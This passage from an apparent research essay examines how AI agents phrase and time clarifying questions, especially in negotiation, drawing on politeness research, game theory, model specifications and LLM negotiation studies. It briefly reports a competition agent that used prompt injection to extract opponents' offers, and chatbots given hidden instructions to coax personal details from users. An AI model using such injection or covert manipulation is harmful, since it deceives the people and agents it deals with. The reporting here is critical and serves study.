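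A considerate speaker does more to soften a heavier threat. If the threat is light, the speaker can simply ask, "When can you come?" If it is heavier, the speaker can add friendliness ("It's a great bike for commuting. Is that what you'd use it for?") or show reluctance to impose ("If you don't mind my asking, what would you use it for?"). If it is heavier still, the speaker can hint or say nothing. "Conversational" seems closest to the friendly kind, since a chatbot that apologized before every question would sound stiff.

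In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Shoshana Blum-Kulka had speakers of Hebrew and English rate different ways of making a request. They considered conventional forms such as "Could you...?" more polite than hints. She explains that a hint imposes on the listener, who has to work out what the speaker wants. A developer can therefore aim for questions that are both polite and clear.

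The theory may not apply equally everywhere. Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) argued that politeness in Japanese has more to do with acknowledging one's place in a group than with protecting anyone's freedom. A prompt that produces tactful questions in English might need changes for other languages.

People may also mind a question less when a machine asks it. In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people answered personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person did. Direct questions might therefore be safer for a chatbot than for a human seller. But a buyer who knows that the chatbot is negotiating for someone else may be as guarded as with any seller.

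### How people react to questions

People tend to like those who ask them questions. Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, had pairs of strangers chat online for 15 minutes and told some participants to ask at least nine questions and others no more than four. Partners liked the first group better and saw them as more responsive, meaning they seemed to listen and care. Follow-up questions, which build on what the partner has just said, were most strongly linked to liking. The researchers also analyzed recordings of speed dates and found that people who asked more follow-up questions got more second dates, although these people might have been more attractive partners for other reasons.

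This suggests that connecting a clarifying question to the partner's last message helps make it welcome. However, the strangers were getting to know each other and had nothing to sell. Unlike a question about hobbies, a follow-up question about someone's budget may show interest in their money rather than in them.

People watching a conversation can react to a question differently from the person being asked. *The Surprising Power of Questions* (Brooks and John, 2018) reports that observers prefer the person who answers to the person who asks. Someone who mostly asks reveals little and can seem evasive. In testing, a judge who reads a finished transcript is also an observer, and may dislike a question that the partner was happy to answer.

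People also overestimate the harm from sensitive questions. In *The (Better than Expected) Consequences of Asking Sensitive Questions*, Hart, VanEpps and Schweitzer (2021) had participants ask conversation partners about subjects such as their finances. The askers expected to make a bad impression, but they made about as good an impression on their partners as people who had asked harmless questions. A prompt with many warnings about tact could lead a model to make the same mistake and avoid questions its partner wouldn't have minded.

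When a search engine asks a clarifying question, the question's usefulness seems to matter more than its tone, and pleasant wording is unlikely to make up for low value of information. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) studied people who received clarifying questions of varying quality while they searched for information. Good questions improved their results and their satisfaction. Mediocre and poor ones did harm, and the paper concludes that not asking may be better in such cases.

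### What a prompt can control

Deng and colleagues publish the full prompt for their clarifier, a separate model that helps an agent serve shop and airline customers. The clarifier receives the conversation so far and must answer either NO, or YES followed by a question. The prompt doesn't mention tone, but it requires a single concise question about what the user intends, one that doesn't repeat earlier questions or ask for data that the agent's tools can retrieve.

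A limit of one question per message is easy to state and check. A partner who receives three questions at once may answer only the easiest, and a list of questions looks like a form. But the limit can waste time. A travel assistant that needs the dates and the budget could reasonably ask for both in one sentence, especially in typed conversation, where each extra message takes a while.

Rules against needless questions are harder to enforce through a prompt. Deng and colleagues tried several larger, untrained models as the clarifier, from Qwen3-14B to DeepSeek-R1. They asked between 3.8 and 5.1 questions per task, compared with 1.3 for the small trained model, but the agent completed about as many tasks either way. Needless questions can also annoy customers. When asked to confirm the gray sneakers, one customer said yes but added, "That's what I asked for."

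In a case that Deng and colleagues present as a success, the clarifier seems to break the rule against asking for data the agent could retrieve. An airline customer says that travel insurance is "already added but not showing", and the clarifier asks whether the reservation includes insurance. The agent then checks the reservation and finds no insurance. It could have checked without asking, and the customer had already said what they believed. A developer can prevent some of these questions more reliably by having the agent search its tools before the prompt allows it to ask anything.

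The layout of a prompt can also cause trouble. Deng and colleagues had to script a reply for their simulated customer, "Who are you talking to?", for when the clarifier sent placeholder text like "Your concise and specific clarifying question to the user here" instead of a question.

The agent can also acknowledge the partner's last message before asking, which makes the question more like the follow-ups that people liked in Huang and colleagues' study. A few words are enough. A long summary takes time to read and can suggest more understanding than the model has.

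The agent can also give a reason for asking. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment in which someone asked to cut in front of people at a library copier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when the person explained that they were in a rush, and 93% agreed when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". With 20 pages, the figures were 24%, 42% and 24%. If questions work the same way, almost any reason will do when asking about a pickup time, but asking about someone's budget needs a good one. The reason should also be true, but a model told to "give a reason" may invent one.

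In the same example from Deng and colleagues, the clarifier mentions the goal of completing the sneaker exchange, then asks, "could you please provide the payment method you wish to use?" This wording gives a reason for the question, shows that the clarifier has understood the request so far, and uses a conventional polite form. But unlike the annoying question above, this one also asks for something new, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the wording contributed.

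An agent can also offer a tentative guess, such as "I'm guessing you need it for tomorrow?" The partner only has to confirm or correct it, and even a wrong guess shows that the agent has been thinking about what they want. But people may go along with a guess that is only partly right. In the bicycle example, "Is it B?" had an information gain of 0.66 nats when only buyers who cared most about pickup tonight said yes. If one in four of the other buyers also said yes, because tonight suited them too, the gain would fall to 0.38 nats. The agent should therefore treat a casual "sure" as weaker evidence than an answer in the partner's own words.

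Finally, a prompt can specify open or closed questions. An open question such as "What matters most to you?" lets the buyer name a goal that the seller hasn't thought of, but it takes more effort to answer than a closed question such as "Is it the price?", which takes almost none but covers only one goal. Offering several options is a compromise, and adding "or something else" leaves room for a goal that isn't listed.

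### Comparing prompts for search questions

Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of such forms in *AGENT-CQ*. They had language models write clarifying questions for 50 web searches, such as "Tell me information about computer programming", and compared them with questions people had written for the same searches.

One method used a basic prompt to get ten questions per search. A second varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, to get more varied questions. A third had a model first list specific things the user might want to know and then write a question about each. The researchers kept 500 questions from each source. For the last two methods, they kept the questions from a larger set that a model scored highest for relevance and for how well they would clarify the search.

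| Source of questions | Candidates per question kept | Average words | US school grade needed to read it | Yes-or-no | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 9.7 | 5th | 81% | 10% |
| Basic prompt | 1 | 10.7 | 7th | 70% | 22% |
| Varied temperature | 3 | 15.7 | 9th | 23% | 73% |
| Needs listed first, GPT-4 | 4 | 23.5 | 14th | 18% | 73% |
| Needs listed first, Llama 3.1 | 4 | 19.0 | 9th | 16% | 41% |

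How a model generates a question can greatly change the question's form. For the programming search, a person wrote, "Are you interested in a coding bootcamp?" The basic prompt produced "Do you want to know about programming tools and software?" and sampling at varied temperatures produced "Are you looking for beginner resources, advanced topics, or something in between?" The first two will usually get a no, which rules out little, while any answer to the third narrows the search.

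Listing the user's possible needs first made questions more specific but harder to read. For a search about atypical squamous cells, GPT-4 then asked which "cytopathological techniques" the user was interested in. A worried patient who has just read "atypical squamous cells" in a test result may not know what such techniques are. The human-written question for the same search was "Would you like to know if there is a cure?"

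Crowdworkers ranked questions from the five sources for 200 sets. They found the varied-temperature questions most helpful and the human questions, which ranked about fourth out of five on average, least helpful. GPT-4o, acting as three judges of differing strictness, also placed these two sources first and last. It rated the usefulness of the varied-temperature questions at 8.4 out of 10, compared with about 4.6 for the basic-prompt questions and 4.2 for the human ones.

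These scores don't show that varying the temperature caused the improvement. Siro and colleagues chose each varied-temperature question from about three candidates, selecting for qualities much like those the judges later scored, but they used every question from the basic prompt. They also suggest that writing several candidates and choosing among them works better than writing one. A developer could probably get much of the benefit by adding that selection step to a basic prompt.

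The varied-temperature questions usually improved search results too. With a simple keyword search, the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant document rose from 0.141 to 0.199. With T5, another search model, the share of searches with a relevant document in first place fell from 62% to 57%, although some other measures improved. A language model played the user, and the search used the words of both the question and the answer. A longer question with several options might therefore have helped partly by adding search terms, regardless of what the user revealed.

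A second test, on questions about eligibility for benefits and similar rules, shows that the best form depends on the task. People asked yes-or-no questions 99% of the time and averaged 9 words per question. GPT-5.1, using varied temperatures, asked yes-or-no questions 12% of the time and averaged 21 words. The judges rated its questions more useful, at 9.15 against 6.92. But the people had written theirs from the text of the rules, which the models didn't see. Someone who knows that a benefit starts at 65 only has to ask, "Are you over 65?" The test didn't measure whether either kind of question led to a correct decision.

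Nobody in the study answered clarifying questions about something they needed help with, so it can't show how the questions would feel in a conversation. The GPT-4o judges' ratings may not show this either. When Siro and colleagues compared simulated answers with human ones, the crowdworkers agreed with one another 89% of the time about which sounded more natural, but the judges matched them only 53% of the time. The judges' ratings of a question's complexity also barely correlated with their overall scores (0.08), so those scores might barely change if a prompt made questions tiring to read.

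### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In 2024, the default behaviors in *Introducing the Model Spec* included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". By February 2025, this had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The change gave models an alternative to asking. For example, a model can plan a trip for two people, say that it assumed two, and let the user correct it.

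The 2025 guideline had the lowest level of authority in the document, so context alone could override it. A user who writes "just give me something quick" wouldn't have to forbid questions explicitly. OpenAI (2025) also explained in a later version why asking matters. If a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, it has misunderstood the task. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask as appropriate, which resembles weighing expected regret without calculating it.

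OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current Model Spec in October 2026, with five core values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped much of its detailed advice on style and added defaults on following social norms. A new part explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. A model that remembers a user's allergy doesn't need to ask about it, but it may also rely on a preference that has changed.

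Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so OpenAI's approach to clarifying questions has probably not changed much. He criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. Deciding whether to ask about a slightly vague request is often such a case.

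Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal, and to ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks that Claude does by itself, so Anthropic encourages it to find ways around the delay, such as posing a question while it keeps working or making choices that are easy to reverse. According to the constitution, a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

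Both companies thus leave the decision to the model's judgment, without giving a threshold. Both documents cover when to ask in more detail than how to phrase the question. Anthropic has been more specific in its system prompts, the instructions it adds to conversations in its own apps. In the prompts it published in late 2025, it told Claude to try to answer even an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to avoid overwhelming people with more than one question per reply. It revises these prompts often.

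Trying to answer before asking suits a chat app better than an agent about to send an email, which may be one reason this advice is in the app's prompt rather than in the constitution. The companies wrote this guidance mainly for assistants that serve a user, so the developer of an agent that bargains for someone will have to add instructions about what to ask the other side.

### Wording the bicycle seller's question

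Suppose the buyer has just asked, "Could I come by tonight?" The seller could reply in any of these ways:

- **Interrogation:** "Why does it have to be tonight? How much can you pay? Who is it for?"
- **Conversational question:** "Tonight should work. So I know what to get ready, what matters most to you: having it today, the price, the condition, or something else?"
- **Too soft:** "Tonight should work! If there's anything on your mind, feel free to mention it, but no worries if not."

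The first reply doesn't answer the buyer's question and demands three pieces of information. "Why does it have to be tonight?" asks the buyer to justify an ordinary request, and "How much can you pay?" makes it obvious how the seller might use the answer. A buyer may leave, or answer only the last question because it seems the most harmless.

The second answers the buyer before asking for anything. It gives a reason, which is honest if the seller really will, for example, charge the lights for a buyer who plans to ride home. The question asks directly about the buyer's goal, and each of the first three options matches a goal on the seller's list. But mentioning the price may encourage the buyer to negotiate.

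The third is friendly, but a buyer with any of the three goals could reply, "Great, see you at seven." If that reply is equally likely under every goal, Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. The seller's confidence score stays at 0.25, so an agent following a policy based on that score would ask again. It could keep sending friendly messages like this one until the buyer arrives without learning the buyer's goal.

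A short prompt for the second version might read:

> You are selling a bicycle and don't yet know what the buyer cares about most. The possibilities are {list of goals}.
>
> Reply to the buyer's last message first. Then ask one question, in a single sentence, whose answer would show which possibility is right. Name the possibilities in everyday words and allow for other answers. You may give a short reason for asking, but only a true one.
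>
> Don't ask for anything the buyer has already told you or that is in the listing. If the buyer has declined to answer, don't ask again.

Requiring the answer to distinguish between the goals guards against the third version. A model told only to be "natural" or "gentle" could comply without really asking. Naming the goals "in everyday words" keeps the model from copying labels such as "assurance about condition" into its message.

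### Testing the wording by itself

Comparing the three replies above wouldn't show how much the wording matters, because they ask for different amounts of information. The first asks for the buyer's budget and the second doesn't. If buyers were less willing to answer the first, the cause could be either its tone or its content.

A fairer test would write one question in several ways. Each version would ask the buyer what matters most: having the bicycle today, the price, the condition or something else. One could be a bare demand ("State what matters most: having it today, the price, the condition, or something else."). Others could use a polite form, add a reply to the buyer's last message, add a reason, or combine these. People who don't know the study's purpose would describe what each version asks for, and the researchers would discard any version that these readers understood differently.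 To control for length, the researchers could pad the shorter versions with a neutral sentence about the bicycle.

Real people would then play the buyer, each with a private goal and a small payment for achieving it. At the same point in every conversation, a program would insert one of the prepared versions at random. The main result would be whether the buyer's answer reveals the goal, as judged by someone who sees the answer but not the wording of the question. The researchers could also record whether buyers quit, how pressured they felt and what deal they reached. The experiment should also include the soft reply as a check. If buyers revealed their goals as often after the soft reply as after the other versions, they would be volunteering information that real buyers might keep to themselves.

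Such a test needs many participants because the effects of wording may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of answers that reveal the goal, the researchers would need about 360 conversations for each version. Simulated buyers would be cheaper, but a language model that feels no embarrassment is a poor substitute for a person when testing whether the wording is embarrassing. SOTOPIA's Social Rules score is also not sensitive enough for this test, since an awkward question seldom breaks a rule.

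A second experiment could test the instruction itself by having a model write its own questions with and without "conversational rather than interrogative" in its prompt. The instruction might change what the model asks as well as how it asks, for example by steering it away from money, so the researchers would need to label what each question asks for and compare questions that ask for the same thing. They should also report how often the instruction led the model to ask about something else or not to ask at all, since an agent that stops asking about money may never learn that the buyer wants a low price.

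## Asking a partner whose interests may conflict

A buyer who understands the seller's question and doesn't mind it may still have a reason to lie or not answer. An agent that bargains for someone therefore can't estimate the value of a question the way an assistant does.

### When the answer may be a bluff

After the buyer asked to come by tonight, the bicycle seller gave a 30% probability to goal A (a low price), 64% to goal B (pickup tonight) and 6% to goal C (assurance about condition). Suppose again that a reply that suits the buyer's goal scores 1, any other reply scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.1. Without asking, the seller offers pickup tonight and expects to score 0.64.

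Now the seller considers asking, "What matters most to you?" If every buyer answers truthfully, the seller always picks the right reply and earns 1. The question is then worth 0.36, the full expected regret.

But a buyer who wants a low price might always claim to want pickup tonight, planning to haggle at the door once the seller has turned other buyers away. The seller then hears "tonight" 94% of the time, and the best response is still to offer pickup tonight. Only the 6% of buyers who care about condition give an answer that changes what the seller does. Asking raises the seller's chance of being right from 64% to 70%, so the question is worth 0.06, less than it costs.

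Bayes' rule can account for the bluff if each likelihood describes what a buyer with that goal would *say*. The table compares this with taking the answer at face value.

| Buyer's goal | Before asking | Chance of saying "tonight" | Belief allowing for the bluff | Belief at face value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a low price | 0.30 | 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| B: pickup tonight | 0.64 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| C: assurance about condition | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

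Goal B is still about twice as likely as goal A, because both kinds of buyer say the same thing. The confidence score rises from 0.25 to 0.43 only because the answer rules out goal C. A trusting seller's score jumps to 1. That seller can't correct the belief later, even if the buyer arrives and offers $20 less, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero.

Asking can even leave a trusting seller worse off. Suppose goal A had started at 60% and goal B at 34%. Without a question, the seller would offer a discount and be right 60% of the time. After asking and believing the answer, the seller would offer pickup tonight to every bluffer and be right only 40% of the time. The proof that information never has negative value doesn't apply here, because it holds only for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly.

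Not every bargain hunter will bluff. In the original example, the question's value falls steadily from 0.36 if none of them bluff to 0.06 if all do, and it stays above the cost of 0.1 until about 87% do. That share is hard to estimate. Xia and colleagues have GPT-4o consider whether the partner's words match a goal in meaning and whether they make strategic sense for someone with that goal. These two criteria can favor different goals. For example, "I need it tonight" matches goal B in meaning, but a bargain hunter could sensibly say it too. A developer could have the model consider, for each goal, what a buyer with that goal would gain by saying this.

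A refusal can be more informative than an answer. If 60% of bargain hunters would dodge the question ("Let's talk when I get there") but only 10% of other buyers would, a dodge raises the probability that the buyer is a bargain hunter from 30% to 72%. The seller should then prepare to discuss the price.

The seller can also make bluffing harder by asking, "I can hold it for you until eight at the listed price. Shall I?" If only buyers with goal B accept, this question is worth 0.30, five times as much as the open question when some buyers bluff. It also serves as an offer, so it doesn't require a separate message. A bargain hunter could still accept and then haggle at the door, but asking for a small deposit would discourage that.

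### Why talk becomes less informative

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. The standard analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, one party knows a fact and sends a message about it, and the other then takes an action that affects both. Each party anticipates how the other will behave. They proved that the informed party divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. They also showed that, when the parties coordinate on the most informative arrangement, the listener does better the more similar their preferences are.

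For example, a department head knows how much a project needs, anywhere from $0 to $100,000. The director wants to grant exactly that amount, and the head wants $10,000 more. The director can't trust an exact figure from the head, because if the director believed it, the head would add $10,000. The director would learn to subtract it, and the head would then add more.

A rough statement can still be honest. Suppose the head says only whether the project needs more or less than $30,000, and the director grants the middle of the stated range, $65,000 for "more" or $15,000 for "less". A head whose project needs $25,000 would like $35,000. Exaggerating would bring $30,000 too much, while telling the truth brings only $20,000 too little, so the head tells the truth.

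The table shows the largest number of ranges the head can credibly distinguish, assuming all needs are equally likely and each side's loss grows with the square of the error.

| Extra money the head wants | Ranges |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 7 |
| $5,000 | 3 |
| $10,000 | 2 |
| $25,000 or more | 1 |

With only one range, the director learns nothing from the head's message. The head doesn't benefit from this, because the director isn't fooled. Before learning what the project needs, both would prefer the arrangement with the most ranges.

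According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when both parties want the same thing, the informed one can reveal everything, as a user can to an assistant, but when one party's gain is always the other's loss, talk conveys no information. Most negotiations fall between these extremes, since both sides usually prefer some deal to none.

The theory is probably too pessimistic about people. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) reports that bargainers who communicate do better than economic theory predicts. Some claims can also be checked, and lying often has consequences for the liar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a continuum. At the other end, people can withhold information but can't lie. Asking for a deposit moves the bicycle sale away from the cheap-talk end.

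### What a question reveals about the asker

When someone asks for unwelcome information, the way they ask also shows the partner how easily a lie would succeed. *Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 101 people who played hiring managers. Each manager knew that junior staff had sued the company over its culture and were still complaining. Each also expected a $1 bonus if the job candidate accepted the offer. The candidate, who was working with the researchers, mentioned past trouble at the company and then asked one of three questions.

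| What the candidate asked | Managers who admitted complaints | Average number of perks mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| What the culture is like now | 12% | 1.9 |
| Whether it's right that there were no major complaints since the lawsuit | 39% | 1.0 |
| How many major complaints there were since the lawsuit | 100% | 0.7 |

The perks included free coffee and "Casual Jeans Fridays". The researchers assigned the questions at random, so the wording caused the difference. Managers rated the candidate about equally well whichever question they heard. In another experiment in the paper, assertive questions about *uncommon* bad behavior did make people think worse of the asker.

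"What matters most to you?" resembles the general question, which was the easiest for managers to evade. The bicycle seller could instead ask, "How far below the asking price were you hoping to go?" A bargain hunter would find this harder to dodge. But the question assumes that the buyer wants a discount, so a buyer who would have paid in full learns that the price is negotiable.

Direct questions can also encourage lying. Minson and colleagues describe earlier research by Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in which people imagined selling something with a hidden problem. Direct questions made them less likely to conceal the problem by saying nothing, but more likely to lie about it. Such questions therefore do an agent more harm than good unless it treats the answers with suspicion.

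### Evidence from human negotiators

Negotiation researchers distinguish *distributive* bargaining, such as haggling over one price, from *integrative* bargaining, in which both parties can gain by trading concessions on several issues. If a buyer cares most about getting a bicycle tonight and the seller cares most about the price, pickup tonight at full price may suit both. To find such a trade, at least one side has to learn what the other cares about.

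Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, tested whether asking helps. In one experiment, both negotiators sought information about the other's interests or both provided it. In another, only one member of each pair was instructed to seek or provide information. Seeking and providing information each gave negotiators a more accurate picture of the other side and led to agreements that were better for both, even when only one negotiator had been instructed. Negotiators who provided information didn't make less profit than their opponents.

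Thompson's study is the best evidence here that asking about priorities improves results, because Thompson changed the instructions rather than watching who asked. Much other evidence is only correlational. Di Stasi (2022), in *Asking Open-Ended Questions Increase Personal Gains in Negotiations*, analyzed 239 negotiations and found that people who asked more open-ended questions tended to get better deals. These questions drew answers twice as long as closed questions or statements did. Despite the title, the questions may not have caused the gains, since skilled negotiators may ask more open-ended questions and also do other things well.

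Answering a clarifying question can hurt a partner whose interests conflict with the asker's. Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues (1999), in *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations*, found in two experiments that negotiators did worse when they revealed their preferences. Experienced negotiators also beat inexperienced ones by a wide margin, especially when the bargaining was distributive and a lot of money was at stake. Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990), in *Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes*, found that sharing information seemed to make agreements more efficient without changing how the two sides split the gains. The risk may depend on what the partner reveals and to whom. Telling a seller that the pickup time matters more than the price can let the two sides trade one for the other, but telling an experienced seller the highest price one would pay mostly helps the seller.

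The partner's motives matter too. *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997) reports that cooperative pairs exchanged information as they worked toward a deal, while self-interested pairs shared little. Exchanging information was associated with more accurate perceptions only in the cooperative pairs. This fits Crawford and Sobel's theory, in which the same amount of talk can convey less when interests conflict.

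### A negotiation competition between language models

The largest study of language-model negotiators is *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), in which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In each scenario, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role.

| Scenario | Agents | Negotiations | Reached a deal | Average messages |
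|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a used table | 254 | 64,262 | 75% | 7.4 |
| Price of a used chair | 197 | 38,612 | 68% | 10.4 |
| Job contract | 197 | 38,612 | 69% | 12.6 |
| Rental contract | 197 | 38,612 | 63% | 19.9 |

An agent selling a chair sent about five messages, so one that only asked a question used up about a fifth of the agent's chances to bargain.

GPT-4.5 rated each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, and a program counted questions in the transcripts. Agents with warmer prompts asked more questions, about 0.2 more per message for each 50-point increase in warmth. Asking questions was strongly associated with reaching a deal, the total value both sides gained and the other side's satisfaction.

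None of this shows that the questions caused better results, because nobody randomly assigned agents to ask more or fewer questions. Warm agents also expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, either of which could have kept the other side talking. Success may also lead to questions, since an agent close to a deal has a reason to ask whether the other side accepts.

Many of the questions may not have been clarifying questions. In one published transcript, a seller called Mr. Nice Guy, whose prompt scored 95 for warmth, asks, "How about we meet in the middle at $90?" and "Does that sound reasonable to you?" but never asks what the buyer wants. The buyer volunteers that a similar chair costs $120 at a local store, which could help the seller justify its $100 asking price, but Mr. Nice Guy ignores this and accepts $80.

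The results also suggest that warmth helped mainly by preventing talks from failing. In the rental negotiation, agents with prompts 50 points warmer earned about 226 more points on average, but about 90 fewer when the researchers counted only negotiations that ended in a deal. In the job negotiation, completed deals were worth about 4,290 points to the two sides together, with a standard deviation of about 87, while failing to agree gave them 1,000. Almost all the variation in joint value therefore came from whether the agents reached a deal, which left little room for questions to improve the trades themselves.

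A randomized test would be easy to run. In half the copies of each prompt, researchers could add an instruction to ask one question about the other side's priorities, then have both versions face the same opponents. At the model prices Vaccaro and colleagues list, 1,000 negotiations would cost less than $2. The test would also need newer models, since GPT-4o-mini may have been too weak to use the information it gained.

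### What the partner would rather keep private

The study by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues showed that people can be less guarded with a computer than with a person. Youngme Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000) found that people also gave a computer more intimate answers if it first offered details about itself, such as its processor speed.

*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 502 people talked to chatbots, some of which had hidden instructions to collect personal details. These chatbots obtained significantly more personal information than ordinary ones. The most effective strategies treated disclosure as a social exchange and did not make people feel much more at risk. A friendly style that makes fair questions more comfortable can therefore also make unfair ones harder to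 notice.

People can also give information away without realizing it. Minson and colleagues describe an experiment by John, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2011) that asked people how ethical a behavior was, with one question for those who had done it and another for those who hadn't. The question each person chose to answer revealed whether they had done it. People disclosed less, and worried more about privacy, when the researchers asked about the behavior directly. A negotiating agent could do the same by asking a buyer to choose between "a quick sale at the listed price" and "some time to talk about the price".

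When the partner is another model, the person it represents may lose the most. Zhou and colleagues found that the models they tested in SOTOPIA sometimes gave away secrets. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, an agent called Inject+Voss used *prompt injection*, text that the other model mistakes for instructions, to make its opponents reveal what they might offer. If an opponent later proposed worse terms than it had revealed, the agent replied, "How am I supposed to do that?" The agent was among the best at claiming value for itself but ranked in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction.

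The usual calculation of a question's value counts only what the asker gains, so it does not prevent questions that harm the partner. If two questions help the asker equally, they get the same value even if one costs the partner $50 and the other costs nothing. A developer could subtract the partner's expected loss from the value, or forbid certain questions, such as those about health, debts or the highest price the partner would pay. Even a purely selfish calculation would rule out some prying. A bicycle seller, for example, has little reason to ask who the bicycle is for, because the answer seldom affects what the seller should do next.

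### Joint gains and exploitation

The same answer can help both sides or only the asker. Suppose a buyer would gain $30 from having the bicycle tonight rather than on Saturday, and staying home tonight would cost the seller $10 in inconvenience. Without the question, the buyer would collect the bicycle on Saturday at a $25 discount. Asking lets them agree on tonight instead, which creates $20 of value.

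| What the seller does with the answer | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Charges $15 for pickup tonight and keeps the discount | $15 | $5 |
| Charges $15 for pickup tonight and withdraws the discount | −$10 | $30 |

In the second case, the buyer would have been better off saying nothing. The question still produced a joint gain, so both cases would score equally well on a measure of total value.

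Those who favor questioning can point to Thompson's results and to the many deals that fail because neither side finds out what the other needs. They can also argue that exploiting the answers is self-defeating. If buyers learn that sellers charge more to people in a hurry, they will stop admitting it when they are, and sellers will lose the information that made better trades possible.

This protection is weak when the parties meet only once. All the negotiations in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition were of this kind, so a reputation for exploiting answers couldn't hurt an agent. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* also quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as warning that a partner with no good alternative may keep negotiating even when treated coldly. Differences in ability add to the problem. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports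 that buyers whose agents were weaker than the seller's tended to pay about 2% more than buyers with equally capable agents.

A partner usually can't tell in advance how the asker will use an answer. The University of Utah College of Law's *Ask better negotiation questions* advises negotiators to show that they are seeking mutual gains, but a friendly explanation doesn't bind the asker to anything. A seller can be more convincing by committing to terms before asking: "The price is $25 off whichever day you come, and staying in tonight would be $15 extra. Which would you prefer?" The buyer can then answer honestly without losing the discount. The seller gives up the chance to charge a hurried buyer more. An agent told only to get the highest price in a single sale therefore has no reason to ask this way unless buyers would otherwise hide their hurry.

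## What questioning does to knowledge and social norms

Xia and colleagues expect their agent to earn a higher Knowledge score in SOTOPIA because it asks questions when its confidence is low. They also expect its Social Rules score not to fall, because it holds back from rash actions.

A seller who isn't sure what a buyer wants is less likely to push an unwelcome offer, but a question can also be rude. A cautious agent might make fewer pushy offers and ask more prying questions, which would be more polite only if its partner minded the offers more than the questions.

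### The experiment

Xia and colleagues compared three versions of their Qwen2.5-7B agent: one with no help, one with GPT-4o's estimates of the partner's goals, and one with the partner's real goal. GPT-4o also played the partner and judged the conversations.

| Scenarios | Agent | Goal | Overall | Total of the other six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 90 | No help | 6.71 | 3.13 | 15.2 |
| All 90 | Estimated goals | 7.32 | 3.45 | 16.8 |
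| All 90 | Real goal | 7.62 | 3.38 | 16.0 |
| 14 hard ones | No help | 5.90 | 2.90 | 14.4 |
| 14 hard ones | Estimated goals | 5.93 | 3.14 | 16.1 |
| 14 hard ones | Real goal | 6.14 | 3.03 | 15.1 |

The last column is the sum of the six SOTOPIA scores other than Goal. Overall is the average of all seven scores, so we multiplied it by seven and subtracted Goal. The paper leaves the Overall score blank for the hard scenarios without help. We filled that cell with 2.90 from *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026), which lists the same model with the same three other figures.

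Across all scenarios, the estimated goals raised the Goal score by 0.61, two-thirds of what knowing the real goal added. On the hard scenarios, they raised it by only 0.03. Over 14 conversations, that comes to less than half a point, and the judge gives only whole points. The paper describes the results on both sets as statistically significant, which is hard to believe for the difference on the hard scenarios.

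Knowing the partner's real goal from the start added only 0.91 points to the third version's Goal score across all scenarios and 0.24 on the hard ones. The best possible answer to a clarifying question would give the agent the same information, so questions about the goal could hardly raise this model's score by more than that, unless they also helped in some other way, such as by building rapport. Not knowing what the partner wants doesn't seem to be the main reason the hard scenarios are hard.

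The agent with estimated goals had a higher Overall score than the one that knew the real goal. Xia and colleagues suggest that an agent with perfect knowledge follows a fixed path, while an uncertain one explores and balances several aims. The uncertain agent's advantage came from the six scores other than Goal, where it earned 0.8 to 1.0 more points in total (last column of the table). This fits the claim about knowledge, since an agent that already knows its partner's goal has less to find out and less reason to ask. But the extra points could also have come from a better relationship, more believable behavior or a better deal. The uncertain agent's prompts also encouraged it to ask natural questions and act boldly when confident, and the paper doesn't mention giving the informed agent the same encouragement.

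### What the experiment leaves open

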